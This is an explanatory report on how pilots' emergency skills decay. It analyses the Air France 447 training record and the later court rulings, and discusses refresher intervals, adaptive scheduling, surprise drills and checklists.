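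These findings are compatible with the "mostly intact" control skills in the 747 study. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues used a stricter limit of one mark. A pilot can fly noticeably less accurately than a well-practised colleague and still meet the looser standard.

The Flight Safety Foundation, however, describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the US standard for an airline transport pilot certificate.

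### What regulators require and advise

US and European airline pilots must pass proficiency checks at least once a year. Since 2019, they have also had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft departs from its intended attitude or speed. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) reports that the rules do not specifically require manual flying practice between annual checks. The checks also do not consistently assess manual flying separately from the use of automation.

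In 2013, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended including manual flying exercises in every pilot's recurrent training and encouraged pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights where practical. The same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration called for pilots to have opportunities to fly manually. In 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely can. Halldale's report that some airlines prohibit this suggests that not all of them follow the advice.

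More hand flying would also address only part of the problem. Casner and colleagues think that following the flight director by hand probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. They recommend some raw-data practice, and frequent practice in navigation and fault diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators. Closer supervision of the automation might help too, but they doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

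There is little evidence on whether the regulators' measures have worked. Leonidov bases the timing of a proposed training programme on an assumed exponential decay curve, not on a trial. Ebbatson tested pilots before regulators issued this advice, and the later simulator studies did not compare pilots before and after it.

An airline could measure the effect of regular manual practice by randomly assigning some pilots to fly two raw-data approaches a month in good weather, while others continued as usual. After six months, examiners who did not know which pilots had practised could test both groups on manual flying, navigation and an unannounced instrument fault. The airline would also need to check its flight data for extra deviations during the practice flights, because hand flying on passenger services carries some risk.

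## Air France 447: a degraded mode the crew had hardly practised

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 lost reliable airspeed readings at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. It was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the copilots began flying by hand. About a minute later the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

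The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The BEA investigates to improve safety rather than assign blame, so it asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded the same way. A mistake that most crews make probably comes from something they share, such as their training or their displays, although pilots across a whole fleet can also lose the same skill.

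### From blocked probes to alternate law

An airliner measures its speed by comparing two air pressures. Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes, measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air, and the difference between the two rises with speed. If ice crystals collect inside a probe, the measured pressure and the displayed speed both fall, even though the aircraft has not slowed down. In an example from the BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots shows only 97, and its altimeter reads about 300 feet too low. The probe's heater usually clears the ice within a minute or two.

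The A330 has three probes that supply three separate computers, so the aircraft can tolerate one blocked probe. On flight 447 all three iced up within a few seconds of one another.

Airbus pilots steer with a sidestick, which sends electrical signals to the flight control computers. Control laws are the rules those computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law limits how far the aircraft can pitch and bank. It also limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, so that the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

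When the flight computers detect unreliable airspeed data, they switch to alternate law. A fall of more than 30 knots in one second triggers the change. The aircraft then loses its protection against stalling and has only a warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound. Sideways movements of the stick normally command a rate of roll, but in the version of alternate law that took effect on flight 447, they moved the control surfaces directly.

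At cruising altitude, the stall warning starts at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above the normal one, which leaves pilots little room for error.

### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left for his rest break a few minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat was flying. He had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on the A330 and the similar A340. The copilot in the left seat, who had 6,547 hours, was monitoring. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

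| Time | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. Alternate law takes effect and the aircraft rolls 8.4 degrees to the right. | The right-seat copilot takes control, moves the stick left and pulls it back. |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | The left-seat copilot asks what it is. |
| 2:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | The left-seat copilot says they have lost the speeds, then reads out messages from the display. |
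| About 2:10:36 | The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing. The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 less than before. | The left-seat copilot has asked several times for a descent. The right-seat copilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. | The right-seat copilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
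| About 2:11:06 | All three speed readings agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet. | The right-seat copilot keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 2:11:37 | The aircraft is descending. | The left-seat copilot takes control. The other takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| About 2:11:45 | At about 35,000 feet the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The speed readings fail and the stall warning stops. | The captain has just returned. The right-seat copilot holds the stick to the left and back for about 30 seconds. |
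| About 2:12:17 | The angle of attack decreases, the speed readings return and the stall warning resumes. | With the engines at idle, the right-seat copilot lowers the nose. |
| 2:13:32 | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 feet. | About 15 seconds later, both copilots move their sticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. | |

The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds and found that the copilot's inputs caused the climb. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Turbulence was light and eased after about 25 seconds. So at first he needed to do little more than keep the wings level and hold the nose where it was.

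When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying needed to lower the nose. He held it up instead, and the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, where it stayed until impact. The BEA considered that recovery was by then uncertain, perhaps impossible.

### What the pilots had practised

The investigators searched each pilot's training record for exercises on unreliable airspeed, stalls and alternate law. Both copilots had earned a type rating, the qualification to fly a particular model, on the smaller Airbus A320 before moving to long-haul aircraft.

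| Exercise | Right-seat copilot | Left-seat copilot | Captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable airspeed, A330 simulator | February 2009 | December 2008 | March 2008 |
| Unreliable airspeed, earlier type rating | None | None | 1997 |
| Stalls and alternate law, earlier type ratings | 2004: flying in alternate law with buffeting; recognising and countering an approaching stall | 1998: flying in alternate law with buffeting | 1990: stall at 33,000 feet; 1997: stall and recovery; 2001: alternate law, and recovery after a stall warning |

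All three had therefore practised for a loss of airspeed in the previous 15 months, but in very different circumstances. The simulator exercise began shortly after take-off and stayed below 10,000 feet. Air France had chosen that phase because errors near the ground are the most dangerous. All the speed sources gave the same false reading, so the computers detected no disagreement and the aircraft remained in normal law, with no warning messages. Pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's pitch and thrust, then perform the emergency manoeuvre from memory. Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise caused little or no surprise because they expected it.

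On flight 447, the airspeed readings disagreed and kept changing, messages accumulated, the stall warning sounded and the control law changed. Neither copilot had practised handling that combination.

Their stall training was also at low altitude. Instructors demonstrated the first signs of a stall and the response to them as a prepared exercise. They could not realistically teach recovery from a full stall, because the simulators had no data on how the aircraft behaves once it has stalled. The pilots did not repeat the stall exercises when they converted to long-haul aircraft or in recurrent training. According to Airbus's training manual, the automatic protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary, but this could be true only while the protections worked.

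The right-seat copilot's last recorded airline stall exercise was nearly five years before the accident. The left-seat copilot's record contains no airline exercise in stall recovery, only the 1998 session on buffeting. Both would have practised stalls in light aircraft during basic training.

The captain had the most relevant training, but his exercise at 33,000 feet dated from 1990, and he was out of the cockpit when the emergency began. He returned a few seconds before the stall warning stopped. Regulations did not require any special teamwork training for two copilots left in charge while a captain rests.

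Like other long-haul pilots, the copilots had made few recent landings. In the previous 30 days, the right-seat copilot had flown 61 hours and made one landing, while the other had flown 39 hours and made two. These figures don't show how much of that time they spent flying manually. An internal Air France safety review had found in 2006 that some long-haul pilots, and some pilots who had trained from scratch for the airline, had weak handling skills.

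### How other crews handled the same failure

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s from five airlines had missing or wrong airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but the aircraft always stayed within safe flying limits, and apart from deliberate descents its altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

These crews kept control, most of them simply by holding the aircraft's attitude steady or descending. The investigators found no sign that any of them had carried out either the memorised actions or the written steps of the unreliable airspeed procedure. Among other things, the memorised actions required pilots to switch off the flight director and, at cruising altitude, hold the nose at 5 degrees. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

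The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 cases. In five, crews chose to descend after hearing it, in one case by 3,500 feet. In a wider comparison of 17 similar events, pilots had noticed the warning, but many considered it inconsistent with what they saw. The warning was working as designed. In alternate law at cruising speed, turbulence alone could raise the angle of attack past the threshold.

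These cases cannot show how often crews lose control in this situation, because the BEA studied only flights for which it had a report from the crew, which excludes any crash without survivors. Crews in the flights it studied normally failed to use the procedure, and flight 447 differed from those flights in its sustained climb.

A TAM flight in 2003 came closer to the same outcome. It was not among the 13 because it had no crew report, but the recorded data show that both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew pushed the nose down hard each time, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes.

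Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France's A330 and A340 crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed, seven of them with a stall warning. The airline found six more cases in its flight data after the accident. It had interviewed most of the pilots who reported an incident and concluded in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate threat to safety. A note to pilots that November described six cases but did not repeat the procedure. It added that crews had not felt an approaching stall, despite the warning. A pilot could easily have taken this to mean that the warning was false, although the briefing for the simulator exercise had listed the warning as a useful aid.

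Airbus told Air France that the memorised actions applied only when safety was at risk, which it did not consider to be the case in cruise. Air France's written procedure did not remind pilots who skipped those actions to switch off the flight director, which became important on flight 447. The airline had also decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old model.

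### Decay, missing training, startle or misleading displays

Skill decay is a weak explanation for the copilots' failure to use the airspeed procedure. They had practised it about four and six months earlier. Tatel's line for accuracy predicts an average loss of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 SD over such intervals. That loss might make a pilot slow or imprecise, but it does not readily explain why neither copilot called for the procedure. Crews on the earlier flights had not used it either.

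Poor transfer from training is a better explanation. The copilots had learned to respond to a single odd reading in an otherwise quiet cockpit, but on this flight they faced many messages in quick succession, none of which identified the problem. The BEA gives the same explanation for why they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure. Both noticed within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the airspeed, but they did not complete the recognition step.

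Skill decay is a more plausible explanation for the crew's response to the stall. Every pilot learns early in training to lower the nose in a stall, but neither copilot did so promptly when the continuous warning began. The BEA points out that the safety system relied on pilots keeping this ability even though they hardly ever met a stall after basic training. Few studies of skill decay cover more than a year, so there is little evidence that the ability would last five or ten.

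The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off called for a nose-up attitude of 12.5 degrees. The right-seat copilot selected full thrust and held the nose at around that angle, but at 38,000 feet the engines did not have enough power for this to work. The BEA thinks he may have recalled the figure without remembering that it applied to take-off. If so, he still remembered the response he was taught but had never learned when to use it.

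Decay explains even less about the copilots' manual flying at high altitude in alternate law. Their records show some practice in alternate law during their A320 courses, but none by hand at cruising altitude. The investigators cite this lack of practical training as one reason for the first abrupt movements of the stick. The copilots' general handling skills may also have declined, but nobody measured them before the accident, so any loss can't be calculated.

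#### The limits of the startle explanation

The BEA considers surprise a normal reaction for any crew in those first seconds. The right-seat copilot had been worrying about the weather and wanted to climb out of the cloud. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled and his altimeter showed a false loss of about 300 feet, so an instinctive pull on the stick is understandable.

The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have concentrated on the roll or the messages and neglected pitch, or he may have more or less deliberately begun the climb he had wanted earlier. They could not establish which. The TAM pilots also pulled back abruptly but responded correctly to the stall warning, which suggests that a startled crew can still recover, but this is only one flight and nothing is known about how those pilots had trained.

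Startle and missing training are largely compatible explanations, because stress can block only a skill that someone already has. The simulator exercise gave Air France pilots almost no practice at acting while surprised.

#### What the cockpit displayed and sounded

Several features of the cockpit made the problem harder to recognise. The crew received no message that the airspeed was unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could make overspeed seem the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and may have masked other sounds. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and then came back, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute just as the aircraft approached the stall, and the copilot seems to have followed them.

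The copilot may also have mistaken the shaking of the stall for buffeting caused by flying too fast. He said later that he had the impression of high speed, and he tried to extend the speedbrakes. Airbus had warned airlines in December 2008 that pilots could confuse high-speed buffeting with a stall, but did not mention that high-speed buffeting does not occur on this type of aircraft. The copilot could therefore have made the mistake because he had never been taught this.

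The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had stalled. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, so the right action seemed to bring back the danger. This cannot explain how the aircraft entered the stall, because the warning had sounded without interruption for 54 seconds by then.

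The displays only partly explain what happened. The left-seat copilot worked out from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing and asked for a descent more than 15 seconds before the continuous warning, but he then returned to diagnosing the fault. He also could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the other stick.

The evidence that the copilots never learned the necessary skills is at least as strong as the evidence that their skills decayed. The records directly show that they had not practised hand-flying at altitude or handling a loss of airspeed with multiple alarms. Their basic stall skills had probably decayed, given the time since their training, but this is an inference. The distinction affects the remedy, because repeating the existing airspeed exercise more often would probably have achieved little. The pilot at the controls had done it only four months before.

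### Acquittal and conviction

In 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the judges found carelessness and negligence but no certain causal link with the crash. They still held both companies liable under civil law.

The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals of Air France and Airbus on 21 May 2026 and fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum. According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the first court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, and that the companies could have prevented the accident if each had fully grasped how serious the probe failure was. The court found that Airbus, among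 other faults, had underestimated that failure and had not informed airlines properly.

Training was central to the case against Air France. According to Zougmore (2026), in *Crash du Rio-Paris*, prosecutors alleged that the airline had trained its pilots too little for icing of the probes and had not told them enough about what to do. Lawyers for the families argued that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. The records support the lawyers' argument about high altitude, but the crew had practised for unreliable airspeed near the ground. The airline's conviction does not in itself show that the judges accepted every allegation about training, or settle whether a better exercise would have changed what the copilots did.

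Both companies have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed the pilots. Airbus's lawyer, Simon Ndiaye, said the ruling had nothing to do with justice, the law or safety. Air France did not respond immediately. Dagouret (2026) reports in *Vol AF447* that both companies then announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. The court reviews how lower courts applied the law but does not retry the facts. The convictions become final only if those appeals fail.

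### Changes to training

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, some of them on pilots' initial and recurrent training, flight simulators and the relief of captains. Regulators and manufacturers were already reconsidering stall training because a Colgan Air turboprop had crashed in the United States in February 2009 after its captain responded wrongly to a stall warning.

Simulators were an obstacle to full-stall training because their data covered only the conditions in which manufacturers had tested the aircraft. Pilots and instructors had no indication when an exercise had gone beyond those conditions, so pilots who practised a full stall could have learned a response that would not work in the air. After the Colgan accident, US investigators recommended minimum standards for simulating full stalls.

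An international group led by the Royal Aeronautical Society also studied how to train pilots for loss of control. It provisionally concluded that pilots should learn to avoid, recognise and escape such situations, and that this training should continue from their first licence through their airline careers. It wanted exercises to include genuine surprise, and suggested combining simulator sessions with theory, video and flights in aerobatic aircraft.

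The upset training that is now compulsory for US and European airline pilots began in 2019, ten years after the accident. This training and the regulators' advice on manual flying cover much of what was missing from the copilots' records, but a pilot who has learned to recover from a stall must still retain that skill between sessions.

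## Keeping a rarely used procedure ready

A pilot who practises stall recovery this spring may need it next week or in eleven months, and the airline cannot know which. When the airline schedules the next practice session, it decides how much skill loss it will accept if an emergency happens before then.

### How often to practise

Suppose that skill declines linearly by r SD a month and that each refresher restores it completely. Over the T months between refreshers, the loss grows from zero to rT. If an emergency is equally likely at any time, the average loss when it happens is rT/2. *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives a rate of 0.08 SD a month for accuracy. With yearly refreshers, the average loss is therefore 0.48 SD, and the loss just before the next refresher is 0.96 SD. These figures exclude the initial loss of 0.25 SD in Tatel's line.

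If a refresher restores only a share q of what people have lost, the rest carries over and adds to the next interval's loss. The total grows until each refresher restores as much as people lose in one interval, rT. From then on, the loss is rT/q just before each refresher and averages rT/q − rT/2.

| Months between refreshers | All restored: average / worst loss | 80% restored: average / worst loss | 50% restored: average / worst loss |
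|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.48 / 0.96 SD | 0.72 / 1.20 SD | 1.44 / 1.92 SD |
| 6 | 0.24 / 0.48 SD | 0.36 / 0.60 SD | 0.72 / 0.96 SD |
| 3 | 0.12 / 0.24 SD | 0.18 / 0.30 SD | 0.36 / 0.48 SD |
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.08 SD | 0.06 / 0.10 SD | 0.12 / 0.16 SD |

A refresher that restores half the loss, held every six months, leaves the same worst-case loss as a fully effective one held every year. If the half-effective refresher were held yearly, the worst-case loss would eventually reach 1.92 SD. This exceeds the average gain from training of 1.49 SD, so in practice people would have almost none of that gain left by the next session.

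A short drill might instead restore a fixed amount of skill. If that amount is at most 0.5 SD, a yearly drill cannot make up for a yearly loss of 0.96 SD, and people get worse each year. They would need the drill about every six months to stay level.

Extra sessions bring diminishing returns. If each refresher fully restores the skill, going from one session a year to two cuts the average loss by 0.24 SD, going from two to four cuts it by another 0.12 SD, and going from four to twelve cuts it by only 0.08 SD more. Sessions also take people away from work. An airline pilot writing for AOPA, a US pilots' association, describes how hard it is to get a twelfth of the airline's pilots into training every month, and says that a nine-month cycle is harder still. A nine-month cycle needs a third more training places each month than a yearly one and, on the figures above, reduces the average loss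 from 0.48 to 0.36 SD.

An employer can also set the interval between refreshers by deciding how much loss it will accept. In the class discussed earlier, 90% passed at the end of training. The share who could pass stays above 80% as long as the average trainee loses no more than 0.44 SD. That allows 5.5 months between refreshers if each restores all the lost skill, or 4.4 months if each restores 80% of it. The interval depends heavily on the task. At the 0.16 SD a month that Tatel found for laboratory tasks, the 5.5-month interval falls to less than three months, and at the 0.05 SD a month he found for real-world tasks, it rises to almost nine.

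The benefit of more frequent refreshers also depends on the shape of the decline. On the power-law curve used earlier, people have lost 59% of their training gain after a year, but most of that loss happens early, so their average loss over the year is 44%. Refreshing every six months would lower the average only to 34%, whereas it would halve the average if the decline were a straight line.

An employer therefore needs its own measurements of skill loss, but many organisations do not collect them. Police forces, fire services and armed forces usually refresh a skill before testing it, so they cannot tell how much people had lost. Recording the first attempt before any practice would take a few minutes per person.

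### What to do in a refresher

People do not always have to repeat the full exercise. They can perform the task again, answer test questions about it, or go through the steps in their heads or on paper. Researchers compared these three methods with having no refresher in experiments on simulated process control, with 240 participants in all. One experiment used a fixed sequence of steps, another a sequence that depended on plant conditions, and another parallel sequences.

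The type of task should influence the choice of refresher. Reviewing the steps on paper can remind an operator of a fixed sequence, but it probably does little for an operator who has to interpret changing plant conditions and decide what to do next. Still, research on complex cognitive skills suggests that even minor refreshers reduce decay. A plant that can free its simulator only once a year therefore has good reason to use simpler methods in between.

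Unlike aviation and shipping, the chemical industry has no common standard for refreshers. *What should I do now?* reports two field studies of short refreshers in that industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergency tasks in virtual reality, and in the other, 45 people practised teamwork in three game-like sessions on the job. Participants liked both refreshers, which showed some potential to counteract decay. The groups were large enough to show that a plant can fit such sessions in, but too small to determine how often it should hold them.

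Practising alone may be a more efficient way to maintain skills than assembling a whole team. In research on teams returning from a period without practice, a little individual practice did much to maintain the team's performance, but a little team practice did not do the same for individuals' performance.

### Spacing the sessions

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) pooled 317 experiments on the spacing effect, the advantage of spread-out practice over a single long session. Participants studied material such as word pairs twice, with a gap between sessions, and were tested after a further delay. The best gap between sessions was longer when the test came later. A gap that suits an exam next week is therefore probably too short for someone who has to remember a procedure next year.

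These experiments measured only verbal recall, and the evidence on physical skills is less consistent. Cepeda and colleagues describe a 1988 review of 47 articles in which spacing improved both learning and retention of motor skills. But in a 1999 review, longer gaps brought smaller benefits for skills such as typing and gymnastics.

In many experiments on spacing, participants practised in the second session until they got everything right. Those with a longer gap between sessions had forgotten more and needed more practice, so the extra practice, rather than the gap itself, may have improved their final scores. Trainers who work to a fixed standard should likewise expect refreshers to take longer after a longer break.

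Unlike the test in a memory experiment, an emergency can happen between practice sessions. A long gap may make the skill last longer in the end, but until the next session people have to rely on whatever they still remember. One compromise, used in the CPR trials, is to start with short gaps and lengthen them later.

Some evidence for this comes from the nursing students whose four CPR sessions were a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, followed them after the fourth session and randomly assigned them to different refresher schedules, which provided the comparison after equal delays that the earlier report lacked.

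At the start of the fourth session, students who trained daily or weekly scored 0.30 SD higher on compressions than those who trained monthly or every three months. Three months later, the students with short gaps had got significantly worse, while the others had not changed. According to the paper's summary, students with longer gaps performed better at three and six months, but in its detailed results the groups no longer differed significantly. Beginners might therefore as well use short gaps, which brought students to a good standard in days or weeks rather than months, as long as refreshers follow.

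### Schedules that adapt to the learner

A fixed schedule gives the same dates to people who forget at very different rates. In the same trial, Oermann and colleagues tested a tool that sets each person's next date from that person's own scores. It uses the Predictive Performance Equation, developed at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which Walsh, Gluck and colleagues set out in 2018. The first part calculates the strength of a skill, M:

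M = N^c × A^(−d)

N is the number of practice sessions so far, and c determines how much each further session adds. A is the average age of those sessions. To calculate it, the model gives a session of age a a weight proportional to a^(−x), so recent sessions count for more. The exponent d is the rate of forgetting, which depends on how far apart the sessions were:

d = b + m × (average of 1/ln(gap + e))

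Here b and m are constants, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Longer gaps make the average smaller, so people forget more slowly. The last step turns strength into predicted performance, P, on a scale from 0 to 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − M)/s))

Performance reaches one half when M equals the threshold τ, and s determines how sharply it changes around that point.

Suppose b is 0.04, m is 0.08 and time is measured in days. Then d is about 0.10 for sessions one day apart and about 0.06 for sessions 30 days apart. If the weighted average age, A, is 180 days in both cases, A^(−d) is 0.59 for the daily sessions and 0.72 for the monthly ones. The same number of sessions therefore leaves a skill about 22% stronger when they are monthly rather than daily.

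In the trial, after every session, the tool fitted the model to the student's compression scores. If the student had not yet settled above the pass mark of 75, the next session came a week later. Otherwise the tool predicted when the score would fall to 75 and scheduled the next session for that date, with a maximum gap of six months. No student had more than ten sessions in the year.

After a year, students on the adaptive schedule and those who practised every three months did about equally well at compressions. Both groups outperformed the students who practised every six months by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Scores varied less in the adaptive group than in either fixed-schedule group. Students in the adaptive group averaged 3.28 sessions, compared with four for the three-monthly group. About half needed only two sessions, and 14% needed more than four.

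A much simpler rule might have worked nearly as well as the equation. Early in the follow-up year, most of the intervals the equation set were close to either a week or six months, so people could instead have been told to come back in a week if they failed and in six months if they passed comfortably. The trial had no group on such a rule, so it cannot show what the equation adds.

Other limits are more serious. Of the 475 students who began, 225 finished, mostly because the others graduated and moved away. Three of the five authors are inventors on the tool's patents, and Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study. The tool also did not take rescue breaths into account, which these students learned more slowly and performed less consistently. An adaptive schedule maintains only the skill it measures, so using one for an emergency procedure first requires a way to score the recognition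 step.

### Practising without a known script

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies resembled those they had practised. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, pilots often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* notes that they also took longer to respond in the unfamiliar cases.

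The experiment did not check how surprised the pilots were, but Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) did in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 pilots the same stall twice and announced it in advance only once. Before the unannounced stall, they told the pilots that the next part of the session was about spatial disorientation, then asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. Half the pilots had the announced stall first.

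| Recovery action | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the autothrottle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to end the stall warning and avoid another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

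The pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond when surprised and 2.0 seconds when warned. Skill decay cannot explain the difference, because they had practised stall recovery earlier in the same session. Some of the delay came from the distraction, since the pilots were looking away from their instruments. Many also missed steps even when warned, so they had not fully mastered the procedure, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that full mastery might have protected them. All the pilots recovered both times, but they lost about 190 feet more on average when surprised.

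A pilot who knows a procedure and has practised it within the past hour can still carry it out badly. More frequent refreshers of the same kind would not fix this. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that people who are surprised may drop a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

#### Unpredictable and varied practice

Another 20 airline pilots took part in a Delft University of Technology experiment on training for surprise. They practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, at different moments and in different winds, and they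 learned the right response after their first attempt.

The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify the failures during training, so an instructor might have thought their training was less effective. Then all 20 pilots took a surprise test in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

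The groups were not perfectly random, because the researchers moved two instructors and one pilot with more experience of light aircraft into the predictable group to balance them. That should have helped the predictable group, which still did worse. A bigger limitation is that the test came straight after practice, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would last for months.

The pilots also faced a false airspeed reading, a surprise unrelated to their practice, and the two groups handled it about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, knowledge they could apply to a new case. It did not make them better at handling surprises in general. Trainers therefore have to decide which principles people will need and vary the exercises around those.

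Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, suggest why even experienced, highly trained pilots sometimes fail to recognise an event. They draw on the psychology of categories, in which some members are less typical than others, as a penguin is a less typical bird than a robin. On this view, a pilot who has met only textbook engine failures may not recognise an unusual one. Varied exercises would expose pilots to these less typical cases.

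#### What to change in a drill

A drill with a known script helps people learn the steps and refresh the movements, but it hardly tests whether they can recognise the emergency, as the BEA's criticism of Air France's airspeed exercise suggests. Trainers can keep the scripted drill for beginners, then withhold the time, then the type of event, and finally the obvious signs. They can also sometimes include a harmless event in which the right decision is to do nothing. Otherwise people may learn that every odd reading in a drill calls for the emergency procedure.

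A drill needs more than noise to be surprising in a useful way. According to *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, sudden, loud or threatening events tend to startle people, while rare, unfamiliar or hard-to-explain events tend to surprise them. A loud bang before a familiar failure lets trainees practise staying calm, but not working out what has happened.

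Surprise drills take more preparation, and they stop working once trainees tell colleagues the scenarios. They can also disrupt real work, so a simulator is usually safer than a working ward or plant. A badly designed exercise can teach the wrong habit. For instance, to experience a full stall, pilots have to continue into it after the warning sounds. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022) examined in *Negative transfer of training* whether this could teach pilots to respond late to a real stall.

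### When a checklist can replace memory

In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues tested checklists for surgical crises, such as cardiac arrest on the operating table, with 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated emergencies. Each team used the checklists in a randomly assigned half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the other half. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

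If a procedure had ten steps like those in the trial and teams missed each one independently, they would complete all ten about 54% of the time with a checklist and 7% without. The trial measured whether teams took the right steps in a simulator, where people expect a crisis, and not whether real patients survived. But it is good evidence that a checklist helps trained staff who have a team around them and a few moments to read.

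An operating team can have one member read aloud while the others work. A bystander alone with a casualty has to stop to read, which may explain the delays in the CPR trials.

Time is the easiest limit to check. People must be able to notice the problem, find the right page and carry out the first step in the time they have. On Air France 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. A crew that needed 15 seconds to realise that the airspeed was unreliable and 20 to find the page would have had 11 seconds left to read and act. For emergencies like this, people have to know the first few actions by heart and can read the rest once things are stable. Memorising only those actions also leaves them less to refresh.

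More basically, a checklist helps only if people choose the right one. If 60% of staff recognised an emergency correctly and half of those performed every step, only 30% would succeed overall.

| Remedy | Recognise the emergency | Then perform every step | Succeed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Checklist | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Recognition training | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Both | 90% | 95% | 86% |

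The checklist is the better single remedy in this example, but even a perfect one could not raise the success rate above 60%. Designers can reduce the problem by organising checklists around what people can see, such as "airspeed readings disagree", rather than around faults they have not yet diagnosed.

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a 2022 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue that advanced aircraft can now get into too many different states for "if-then" checklists to cover them all. Adding more checklists also makes the right one harder to find. For emergencies that have no checklist, people also need to practise general actions that keep the situation stable while they think.

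### Changing the procedure instead of the person

Training has to be repeated for every new employee and after every long break, but a simpler procedure helps everyone who uses it, including people who have missed their refresher. The easiest way to simplify a procedure is to remove steps. In compression-only CPR, for example, the rescuer leaves out the breaths.

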